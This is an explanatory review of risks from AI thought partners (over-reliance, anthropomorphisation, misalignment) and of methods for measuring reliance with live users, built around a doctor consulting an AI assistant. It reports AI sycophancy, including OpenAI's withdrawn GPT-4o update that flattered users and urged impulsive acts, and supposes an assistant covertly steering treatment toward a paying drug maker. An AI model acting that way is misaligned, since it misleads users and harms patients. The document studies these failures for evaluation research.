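# Over-reliance, anthropomorphisation and misalignment in AI thought partners, and how to measure them with live users

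## What an AI thought partner is, and the three risks

An AI thought partner is an AI system that works with a person on tasks such as planning, deliberating or writing. Familiar examples are chatbots that run on large language models, which learn the patterns of language from huge collections of text and use them to generate replies. Unlike a calculator, which only returns a result, a thought partner takes part in the user's reasoning and may supply the question, an objection or the first draft of the conclusion. This creates three risks. People may rely on the system when they should not (over-reliance), they may attribute a mind and intentions to it (anthropomorphisation), and its behaviour may serve aims other than theirs (misalignment).

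*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) defines a thought partner as any entity, human or AI, that works with someone to advance some aspect of thinking. It lists five modes of such work. Collaborative planning is deciding together what to do. Collaborative learning is solving problems together and finding the gaps in what someone knows. Deliberation includes debate and critical review. Sensemaking is fitting scattered evidence into an account of what is going on. Creation and ideation includes brainstorming, co-design and criticism of ideas.

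Medicine, one of their examples, is useful for following the risks. Suppose a family doctor is seeing a man who is short of breath and has a swollen calf. She talks the case through with an AI assistant, which is mostly sensemaking, with some deliberation once there are rival diagnoses to compare.

Collins and colleagues set three requirements for a good thought partner, phrased from the user's side. "You understand me" means that the system takes account of the user's goals, plans, limits and beliefs, which may be false. "I understand you" means that the user can follow what the system does and why. "We understand the world" means that the system is accurate and that it and the user share a picture of the task. For the doctor, a good assistant would allow for her having ten minutes and no scanner, show her why it ranks a blood clot in the lung above asthma, and be right about how clots present.

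In 2024 the same authors judged that no medical system yet met these requirements. They also doubted that training ever larger models on human text would reliably produce one, and argued for building explicit models of the user and the world into the system. Their paper uses "thought partner" loosely for anything one thinks with, and strictly for a system that meets the three requirements. The loose sense is more useful for studying risk, because people already reason with systems that fall well short of the requirements.

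### Reliance, too much and too little

Reliance is the act of adopting a system's output or leaving a decision to it. A doctor over-relies if she prescribes an antibiotic because the assistant suggests a chest infection, even though she has noticed signs in the patient's calf that she knows could mean a clot. She under-relies if the assistant suggests a clot and she dismisses it because an earlier version once embarrassed her. Collins and colleagues worry about both. Over-reliance could also stunt critical thinking over time, while under-reliance could keep people with little training in AI from benefiting.

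Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experimental studies, define over-reliance narrowly as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A doctor who accepts everything a very accurate assistant says will usually get good results without showing that ability. These narrow definitions require advice that is clearly right or wrong, which conversation often doesn't provide. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, therefore also count inappropriate delegation as over-reliance, and point out that it is hardest to detect in life choices and ethical judgments, which have no benchmark for a correct answer.

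Over-reliance among doctors can be large, at least in the laboratory. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so these figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice. Products in use may not be wrong as often as these suggestions were.

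A trial closer to the doctor's consultation gave a milder result. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 family doctors conduct 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with a live diagnostic assistant and some with no outside help. The right diagnosis appeared among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong answer 55.8% of the time. But doctors who could not see it landed on that answer 38.8% of the time anyway. Agreement with a bad suggestion is therefore not proof of reliance on it, because some mistakes come naturally to both parties. The gap between the two figures hints at over-reliance but was not statistically significant.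 (One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.)

Trust, unlike reliance, is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the system. The doctor may distrust the assistant but accept its suggestion because the waiting room is full, or think highly of it but overrule it on this patient. Ibrahim and colleagues describe the relationship between trust and reliance as non-linear because saving time, cutting workload and avoiding risk also influence what people do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts anthropomorphising, trusting and relying on AI into a single risk category. That may be good enough for ranking risks, but an evaluator who merges them cannot tell which one an intervention has changed.

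### Human-centred and human-like

Anthropomorphisation means attributing human qualities, such as a mind, feelings or intentions, to a system. Collins and colleagues introduce it by distinguishing a human-centred partner, which fits its user's needs and limits, from a human-like one, which presents itself as a person. The requirement "I understand you" makes the two easy to confuse, because people most readily understand anything that talks by treating it as another person. An assistant that lays out its evidence in the order in which a clinician reasons is human-centred, whereas one that tells her it has a bad feeling about this patient is human-like, and that remark doesn't help her understand how the system arrived at its ranking.

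Their example is ELIZA, a 1960s program that shows how simple software can be and still produce the effect. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains how it worked. The program searched a typed sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a template attached to that keyword, and put the pieces into a stock reply. It could answer "I am" followed by some words with "How long have you been" followed by the same words, whatever they meant. If it found no keyword, it printed a remark without content or reused something from earlier.

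Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the manner of a psychotherapist because a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can profess to know almost nothing about the world without seeming ignorant. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist asks to hear about boats, the patient assumes that the question has a purpose. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA and credited it with background knowledge and insight, all of which, Weizenbaum wrote, was "the speaker's contribution to the conversation." According to Smithsonian magazine, he later recalled that his secretary had asked him to leave the room so that she could go on talking to ELIZA in private. The program was human-like in the one respect that mattered to its users, but it was hardly human-centred, because it had no representation of what anyone wanted.

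ELIZA also shows why we need separate names for what the system does and how the user interprets it. A human-like cue is something the system does that invites anthropomorphisation, such as claiming a feeling or a past experience. Anthropomorphisation is the user's attribution of human qualities to the system. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, and use "anthropomimesis" for when designers deliberately add such cues.

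Human-like cues do lead people to see an AI as more human, though sometimes only slightly. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight versions of a decision-support agent that differed in how human-like or machine-like they seemed. The version people saw accounted for under 2% of the variation in how human they found the agent, and writing style had the largest effect. People can also come to see a system as more human when only the way it is described changes. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Those who saw the companion video credited the models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions, than the other groups did. But *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions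 of AI?* (2026) reports that human-like wording in descriptions of AI systems made no meaningful difference to how people saw them. Counting the human-like cues in a chatbot's output is therefore a poor way to estimate what its users believe about it.

### Whose aims the behaviour serves

AI safety researchers use "misalignment" for a wide range of failures. Here it means a mismatch between the aims a system's behaviour serves and its user's aims. Collins and colleagues mention systems that act towards the wrong goal, give wrong or misleading information, or violate safety constraints. In the consultation, an assistant tuned by its developers to keep visits short might favour diagnoses that need no further tests, or understate how often a clot occurs without chest pain. Either error would be a fault in the system. If the doctor acted on it despite having reason to doubt it, she would also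 be over-relying on the assistant.

They end with a harder case, a partner that is superficially aligned with its user while it serves more powerful interests. For example, an assistant might praise the doctor's first hunch and then put a drug whose manufacturer pays the developer at the top of its suggested treatments. She would leave pleased and rate the conversation highly if asked, but her rating would be no evidence that the system had served her. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, can produce the same praise even when no one is paying the developer.

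The first requirement for a good partner makes this worse. To help the doctor, the system needs a model of what she believes and when her attention lapses. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is just as useful for misleading or manipulating her.

### How the risks might feed one another

The three risks may form a chain, but each link is a hypothesis, and the evidence is stronger for some links than for others. Human-like cues may lead the doctor to see the assistant as a colleague and so trust it more. With more trust, she may rely on it more and check its suggestions less, and then fail to notice when they serve an aim that is not hers.

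Studies of the first link disagree. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) found that a chatbot's warmth and its apparent grasp of the user's perspective affected both how human it seemed and how much people trusted it, based on more than 2,000 conversations with 115 participants. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) varied a chatbot's name, tone, response speed and warmth in an experiment with 2,400 people in six countries. Participants saw the most human-like version as more human. But in a game with real incentives, they entrusted no more points to that version than to the least human-like one, and the data ruled out all but a very small difference. However, the conversations were single sessions of small talk on topics such as food, so a worried patient or a hurried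 doctor might respond differently.

Reliance may depend more on which human qualities people attribute to an AI than on how much they attribute overall. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people to rate ChatGPT's mental capacities and to answer questions about the populations of countries. Participants could change each answer after seeing advice supposedly from ChatGPT. Those who thought it more conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they were no more likely to take its advice. People who thought it more intelligent took the advice more often. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, the human-like design did not change ratings of intelligence or competence. Together, these results suggest that friendly cues may fail to raise reliance because they do not make the system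 look more capable. This is a guess that combines results from different tasks, and the link between attribution and advice-taking is only a correlation.

The same study gives more support to the second link, from trust to reliance. Participants who reported more trust in the advice on the task also followed it considerably more often. The third link has the least evidence. The radiologists and family doctors received wrong suggestions, but not from a system that pursued someone else's interests, and none of these experiments tested whether heavy reliance hides that kind of misalignment.

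Misaligned behaviour may also cause over-reliance. Ibrahim and colleagues list sycophancy, alongside human-like language, among the suspected causes, since users have little reason to check a partner that keeps agreeing with them. Their reliance would then keep them from noticing the sycophancy.

### Risks by level

The doctor's consultation is a single event, but some harms emerge only over a longer time or across more people. *Identifying, Evaluating, and Mitigating Risks of AI Thought Partnerships* (Oktar, Collins and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks into three levels: real-time risks from a single interaction, individual risks from one person's extended use, and societal risks from wide deployment. At each level, it separates performance (whether the model behaves as it should) from utilisation (whether people use the model as they should). The table lists the resulting six categories, with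 examples adapted from the paper.

| Level | Performance | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Generic deliberation: the AI leads a doctor towards diseases that are common worldwide but rare locally | Credit assignment: after a joint misdiagnosis, it is unclear whether doctor or AI is to blame |
| Individual | User manipulation: the AI nudges a policymaker towards policies that benefit its developer | Cognitive atrophy: a doctor who always consults the AI gets worse at forming hypotheses |
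| Societal | Systemic fragility: an outage disrupts central banks that depend on the AI | Homogeneity of thought: officials who all use one model write policies that miss local needs |

The three risks do not match this grid's categories exactly. Misalignment falls mainly under user manipulation. The grid includes cognitive atrophy, the long-term result of over-reliance, but has no separate category for a single mistake like the doctor's bad prescription. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a failure of judgment in a given instance, from overdependence, a pattern of letting the system replace one's own thinking. Either can occur without the other. The grid also has no category for anthropomorphisation, perhaps because a belief about the system does no harm until it changes what someone does.

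The column headings matter more for anyone planning an evaluation. Oktar and colleagues observe that past work has focused on performance, which researchers can partly assess from a model's output. Utilisation depends on what a person does with that output, so assessing it requires studying people as they use the model.

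## Why tests of a model's answers miss these risks

A static evaluation scores a model's answers to fixed prompts, with no person in the exchange. To test the doctor's assistant this way, an evaluator might describe the man with the swollen calf in a paragraph, list four possible diagnoses and give the model a point for choosing the blood clot. The evaluator records the prompt, answer and score for each case, then compares the model's average over a few hundred cases with those of other models. MMLU, a widely used benchmark (a standard set of test questions), works this way, with multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

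The doctor works through her case in pieces rather than reading it as one tidy paragraph. She types that a patient is short of breath, reads a reply about asthma, then remembers the calf and mentions it. The second reply may or may not revise the first. Meanwhile, she forms an opinion of how good the assistant is, and perhaps of what sort of thing it is. Then she writes a prescription. A static evaluation leaves out how the exchange went, what she made of it, and what she did and believed afterwards. These omissions are serious for a thought partner, since Collins and colleagues distinguish it from other tools by its relationship to the user.

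Tests of a model's answers miss over-reliance because they don't record what people do with those answers. A wrong diagnosis scores zero whether the doctor would have caught it or acted on it. The tests also miss some causes of over-reliance. Besides the model's behaviour, Ibrahim and colleagues point to the design of the interface and the user's experience and cognitive biases, which these tests don't measure.

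Tests of a model's answers miss anthropomorphisation because they don't record how users see the system, and counting human-like cues is a poor substitute.

Misalignment is easier to see in a model's answers than over-reliance or anthropomorphisation, because it is a property of the system's behaviour. But a benchmark question has no user whose aims the model could fail to serve, and the model can't flatter an opinion that nobody has expressed. A test that stops after one answer also misses behaviour that takes time to develop. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, point out that some patterns, such as encouraging a user's dependence, become worrying only when repeated, while others appear only after several turns.

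### When the information arrives in pieces

How a conversation unfolds affects even whether a model's answers are correct. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 existing benchmark instructions into pieces, covering six tasks that included writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems. One problem asked how long a boy would need to make a given number of snowballs, given how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. In the split version, the first message asked only how long it would be before he was ready, and later messages supplied the details one at a time. A simulated user, played by a language model, chose which piece to reveal next and reworded it to fit the conversation. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each format, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

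Every model did worse on every task when the information came in pieces. Scores were 39% lower on average than with the complete instruction. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries and from 91.7% to 70.7% on arithmetic. The rewording explains little of this drop, because models kept 95.1% of their original score on average when Laban and colleagues put all the pieces into one message as a list. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to worsen performance.

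Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs. The researchers defined a model's aptitude on an instruction as the 90th percentile of its scores over repeated runs, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, whereas unreliability rose by 112%. On the same instruction, a model's good and bad runs were about 50 points apart. Models tended to propose a full solution too early, fill the gaps with guesses and then rely on their own mistaken attempts. A doctor could meet this problem if her assistant settled on asthma before she mentioned the calf. She also has only one conversation, rather than ten to compare, so she can't tell whether she got a good run.

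More recent models still have the problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores dropped by between 0.137 (Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model). Grok scored highest on complete instructions, but Luna's score dropped least in conversation, so ranking models on single prompts would not have shown which was least affected.

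They then replayed finished conversations, keeping the user's messages but replacing all of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 0.027, but many individual outcomes changed. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals were probably chance. When the researchers repeated 60 edits to single replies, chosen for their large effects, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs. Still, the experiment suggests that a model's earlier replies can help or harm its next answer, which a single-prompt test can't detect because it includes no earlier replies.

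Researchers disagree about the cause. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, attribute the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of capability. They report that their method for closing that gap reduces the loss considerably. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that the loss persists when a system retrieves documents before answering, and that a retrieval method's results on single questions do not predict how well it performs in a conversation.

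The medical version of this result is particularly relevant to over-reliance. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, reports that GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question and 59.0 after it. Claude Haiku began at 72.3 and had lost 25 points by the third question. Follow-up questions may be harder, so the conversation may not have caused the whole drop. The cause hardly matters to the person asking, though, because a good first answer is a natural reason to stop checking, and the later answers were worse.

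None of these experiments involved live users. Laban and colleagues suspect that theirs understates the loss, because the simulated user stayed on topic and always supplied everything the model needed. But a real user might notice the model's mistake and correct it.

### When a person asks the questions

Interactive evaluation scores an exchange of several turns and its effects on the person, as well as the final output. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared it with static evaluation by testing models alone, people alone and people working with a model on the same 396 MMLU questions, which covered mathematics, physics and moral scenarios. The 650 participants in the main study answered a few questions by themselves and then the rest with an unnamed chatbot, which ran on either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. They could ask the chatbot whatever they liked, and they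 earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer.

The models' own scores poorly predicted how well people did with them. When the models answered in free text on their own, GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 percentage points. People using GPT-4o beat people using Llama by only 9 points, or by 5 if they had tried each question themselves first. An organisation choosing between the two on benchmark scores would have greatly overestimated how much the choice mattered to its staff.

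Predictions for individual questions were no better. A model's accuracy on a question correlated at about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using that model. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been around 0.9 if the two had measured the same thing.

One reason is that people use chatbots differently from how benchmarks test them. Participants entered the question more or less as written, got an answer and submitted it in only 34% of conversations. The researchers also looked at more than 300 conversations in which the participant submitted a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o, tested alone, had got right 50 times out of 50. In 43% of them GPT-4o never gave a clear answer, and in 21% it gave a wrong one, often because the participant had asked something vaguer or left out a crucial detail. In the other 36% it gave the correct answer, but the participant submitted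 a different one.

Those last cases look like under-reliance, although some participants may just have been careless. The benchmark score for all these questions was 100%, which did not show that some users would fail to get the right answer from the model and others would get it but not use it. The first group needs a model that asks better questions, while the second needs to be able to recognise a good answer.

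Some participants tried each question alone before using the chatbot, so their answers give a rough measure of how much it helped or harmed them. With the chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Some of that 10% may not be over-reliance, because people may have abandoned a correct answer without any bad advice. Telling these cases apart would require knowing what the chatbot told each person.

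The conversations were also fairly artificial, because paid participants were working through assigned multiple-choice questions. Both models are now old as well. The exact gaps are therefore unlikely to carry over to a doctor asking about a patient she is seeing, but she too will leave things out and phrase her question in her own way.

ChatBench recorded what people did with the answers but much less about what they thought of each one. For an earlier study, *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions*, Collins, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built CheckMate, a platform on which people work with a model and rate every reply. Participants, from undergraduates to professors, tried to prove undergraduate-level theorems with InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 without knowing which model they were using. They scored each reply from 0 to 6 for mathematical correctness and, separately,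 for helpfulness.

Across 261 rated interactions, correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.83, but the exceptions show that one can't replace the other. One participant rated a reply from GPT-4 at 2 for correctness, because it contained several critical errors, but at 4 for helpfulness, because it outlined a correct proof and named the right theorem. Other replies were entirely correct but so long-winded that they were only moderately helpful. A static test that marks proofs right or wrong would have rejected the useful reply and passed the long-winded ones.

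More troublingly, some participants who could not check the proofs rated incorrect replies as completely correct. Before using a model, they had reported low confidence that they could solve the problem alone. An evaluator would need both the transcript, to find the mathematical error, and the ratings, to see that the user had accepted it. Collins, Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest asking outside experts to rate the conversations as well.

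CheckMate also recorded how people's questions changed during a conversation. Their first messages mostly requested definitions or general facts, pasted in the problem, or asked for help with a single step. By the second message, many were correcting the model or asking why it had done something. Sometimes the model apologised and repeated its mistake, and these "frustration cycles", as the researchers call them, continued until the user gave up. People with little experience of AI were more likely to paste in the whole problem at the start. A static benchmark therefore resembles a novice's first message and doesn't test the exchanges that follow.

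### How a sycophantic model passed its checks

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered and agreed with its users so readily that the company withdrew it within days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). Its more detailed second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the model came to be released. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. Besides flattering people, the new version had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

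OpenAI had checked the update in several ways. Offline evaluations, which are static tests of areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, "generally looked good". Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users, though they also covered the model's answers in high-stakes situations such as conversations about suicide. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results with the old one, people seemed to like it. Some of the OpenAI experts who tried the model said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. It released the update on the strength of the good test results, despite some testers' unease.

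The A/B test also missed the problem, even though it involved live users. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. Sycophancy can improve all of these, just as praising the doctor's hunch would lead her to rate the consultation more highly. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. The model had therefore been trained partly on user approval, so a test that partly measured approval was likely to come out well.

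*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* attributes the model's sycophancy partly to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Nobody measured whether users were better off for having taken the model's advice, and asking them whether they liked it could not show this.

OpenAI's best warning was the unease the testers felt when talking with the model. The company has since promised to give such testing more weight and to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good. This account is OpenAI's own and gives no scores for any of the checks, so outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was.

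### What static tests are still good for

Static tests are cheaper than evaluations with people. ChatBench compared two models with 650 participants, whose base pay comes to $3,250 at five dollars each, before any bonuses. For each method of testing the models alone, the researchers collected nearly 40,000 answers without recruiting anybody. A developer can rerun a static test the same afternoon it produces a new version, but a study with people needs new participants, or old ones who have already seen the questions.

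Repetition also makes static tests comparable across models. If every model gets identical prompts, differences in their scores can't be due to one model having more patient users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues criticise capability benchmarks but acknowledge that verifiable answers let developers improve models quickly. They add that this concentrates effort on subjects where success has a single definition. Tight control also helps research. Laban and colleagues could rule out rewording as the main cause of the 39% loss only because they could give the models the same pieces in a single message.

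Some of the weaknesses are easy to fix. Chang and colleagues first tested the models as many leaderboards do, by making them reply with a single letter. The scores differed from those of people using the models by 21 percentage points on average. When the researchers let the models answer freely and extracted the answer afterwards, the difference fell to 10 points. That is still a large difference, but the change required no participants.

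It also helps to test the product people will actually use. Evaluators often test a model through its API, a connection meant for other software, and the results may not hold for the chatbot (*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, 2026).

For the three risks, static tests work best as a screen for problems visible in the answers. An evaluator can check how often a model gets facts wrong and whether it sounds as sure of its errors as of its correct answers, since users are least likely to catch confident errors. Other prompts can test whether it claims to have feelings or a childhood, or whether it agrees with a mistaken opinion. A simple set of prompts of this last kind might have caught the sycophancy in OpenAI's April update, which the company's existing static tests missed partly because none of them looked for it. OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations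 to its release process after the rollback.

A bad result on such a screen is a good reason to fix a model before people use it, but it doesn't establish how they would fare with it. On 44% of the questions in ChatBench, people working with Llama did better than Llama alone, partly because they spotted some of its mistakes. A good result is even weaker evidence of how people would fare. The doctor may still see an assistant that never claims a feeling as a wise colleague, and she may stop checking one that is right 95% of the time.

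## Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance during a conversation

To tell whether an assistant changed a doctor's mind, an evaluator needs to know what she thought before it answered. The simplest way to find out is to ask her. In the judge-advisor procedure, which comes from research on advice between people, a participant (the judge) gives a first answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The doctor might write down asthma, read the assistant's answer, which suggests a clot, and then change her diagnosis or keep it.

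The crudest measure is the agreement rate, the share of final answers that match the advice. It counts the doctor as relying on the assistant even if she had already thought of the clot. The switch fraction avoids this by including only cases in which the user's first answer differed from the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the share of these cases in which the user switched to agree with the system.

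When the answer is a number, researchers can also measure how far someone moved:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the doctor first estimates a 20% chance of a clot, the assistant's estimate is 60%, and she settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it in full. The weight is undefined when her first answer equals the advice.

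None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore propose a two-part measure:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after right advice. A low value means under-reliance.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice. A low value means over-reliance.

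Both leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because agreement alone doesn't show reliance. This makes sense for an independent adviser but causes a problem with a sycophantic one. If an assistant repeats every first answer the person gives, the two never disagree, so an evaluator can't calculate either share, however many mistakes the assistant confirms.

### One hundred decisions

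Suppose that a group of doctors makes 100 decisions, each between two possible diagnoses, and that the assistant is right in 80 of them.

| First answer | Advice | Decisions | What the doctors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 30 switch, 10 keep their answer |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 switch, 4 keep their answer |
| Right | Right | 40 | All stay right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | All stay wrong |

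Accuracy rises from 50% to 74% (30 + 4 + 40), still below the assistant's 80%. Relative AI reliance is 30/40, or 0.75, and relative self-reliance is 4/10, or 0.40. The doctors switch to the assistant's answer in 36 of the 50 disagreements, and their final answers match its advice in 86 cases.

The 86% agreement rate overstates how much the doctors relied on the assistant, because in 50 of those 86 cases they had already given the same answer. Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is the bigger problem depends on whether one compares counts or shares. Under-reliance caused more mistakes, since the doctors rejected right advice ten times and accepted wrong advice six times. But when the advice contradicted their own answer, they accepted 60% of the wrong advice and rejected only 25% of the right advice, so they were worse at resisting wrong advice than at accepting right advice. An evaluator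 should report both counts and shares.

Schemmer and colleagues count reliance as appropriate only when the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. These doctors do not meet that standard, because they would have scored 80% by accepting all of the AI's advice. Doing so would have given them a relative AI reliance of 1 and a relative self-reliance of 0.

Comparing the two shares also shows whether people can tell good advice from bad, since someone who switched at random would switch equally often whether the advice was right or wrong. The doctors switched 75% of the time when the advice was right and 60% when it was wrong, so they had some ability to tell the difference, but not much.

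By this standard, the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure is less encouraging than they suggest. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, then showed them an AI's verdict and let them change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong about half of them. Participants who saw only the verdict kept 71.9% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, which Schemmer and colleagues take as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But this group followed wrong advice almost as often as right advice (28.1% and 29.6% of the time), so they seem to have mostly ignored the AI.

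Other participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. They followed right advice 38.9% of the time and wrong advice 30.5%. This was better, but the increase in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant.

Explanations don't always help in this way. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with those that only pointed to features of the case, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. When most advice is right, people can raise an overall score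 just by following more of it.

### What the mistakes cost

In the hundred decisions, the doctors did worse than the assistant alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more, yet they accepted most of the wrong advice that contradicted them. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that results in published studies often seem to conflict in the same way. The researchers resolve this by separating how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it.

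Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that someone follows the AI when its answer differs from their own. With two options, this is the switch fraction, so the doctors' level is 0.72. They then compare this level with that of an ideal decision-maker, who makes the best possible use of the same information. If the information always revealed which side was right, the ideal decision-maker would follow the assistant in 40 of the 50 disagreements, a level of 0.80. By this definition, the doctors under-rely overall, even though they over-rely in six individual cases.

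The ideal decision-maker would get 90 decisions right, 16 more than the doctors. To explain the gap, Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the doctors did. The doctors followed it in only 36 disagreements, and anyone who does the same must turn down at least four right suggestions, so the best possible score is 86. The four points between 90 and 86 are the reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too seldom or too often. The 12 points between 86 and 74 are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

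To make studies comparable, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most a person and an AI could gain by working together. Here that gain is ten points, because the ideal decision-maker scores 90 and the assistant alone scores 80. The reliance loss is therefore 0.4 and the discrimination loss is 1.2. Reminding the doctors that the assistant is usually right would address the reliance loss, but they would need help working out which suggestions are wrong to reduce the larger discrimination loss.

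Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Participants followed the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions, so a general warning about over-reliance would not have helped them much.

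A second reanalysis covered Lai and Tan's study of fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers when they were added to the AI's. An experiment like this has little chance of showing that people and AI do better together than the AI does alone. An evaluator can run a small pilot to check whether people's answers add anything useful to the AI's.

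The method's weak point is its ideal decision-maker, whose score of 90 in the example depends on knowing who is right in every case. Real information rarely makes that possible, so Guo and colleagues also calculate a more cautious estimate by grouping similar cases together. If the doctors could not tell which suggestions were wrong, their best policy would be to follow all of them, and a level of 0.72 would be further from ideal than it first appeared.

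### Accepting weaker evidence

An assistant can also change how much evidence people want before they say yes, without changing how often they are right. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgments about whether something is present, separates the two. It starts from the hit rate H (how often someone says yes when the thing is there) and the false alarm rate F (how often they say yes when it isn't):

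sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a doctor suspects a clot in 84% of patients who have one and 16% of those who don't. Her sensitivity is 2 and her criterion is 0. If those rates rise to 93% and 31%, her sensitivity is still about 2 but her criterion falls to −0.5. She is just as good at telling the two groups apart, but she accepts weaker evidence and raises almost twice as many false alarms. With equal numbers of patients in each group, her accuracy would fall only from 84% to 81%.

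In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) looked for such a shift in 290 people doing word puzzles. Each puzzle showed 16 words, some of them deliberately misleading, and participants judged whether a particular theme was present. Some participants had no assistance. Others received a recommendation that was right 70% of the time, presented alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Another group could explore the evidence but received no recommendation.

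Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But all three groups that received recommendations had a lower criterion than the unassisted group, by 0.19 for the recommendation alone and 0.34 when it came with an explanation. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had roughly the same criterion as the unassisted group, but they took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for people who received only a recommendation. Participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their criterion was no different.

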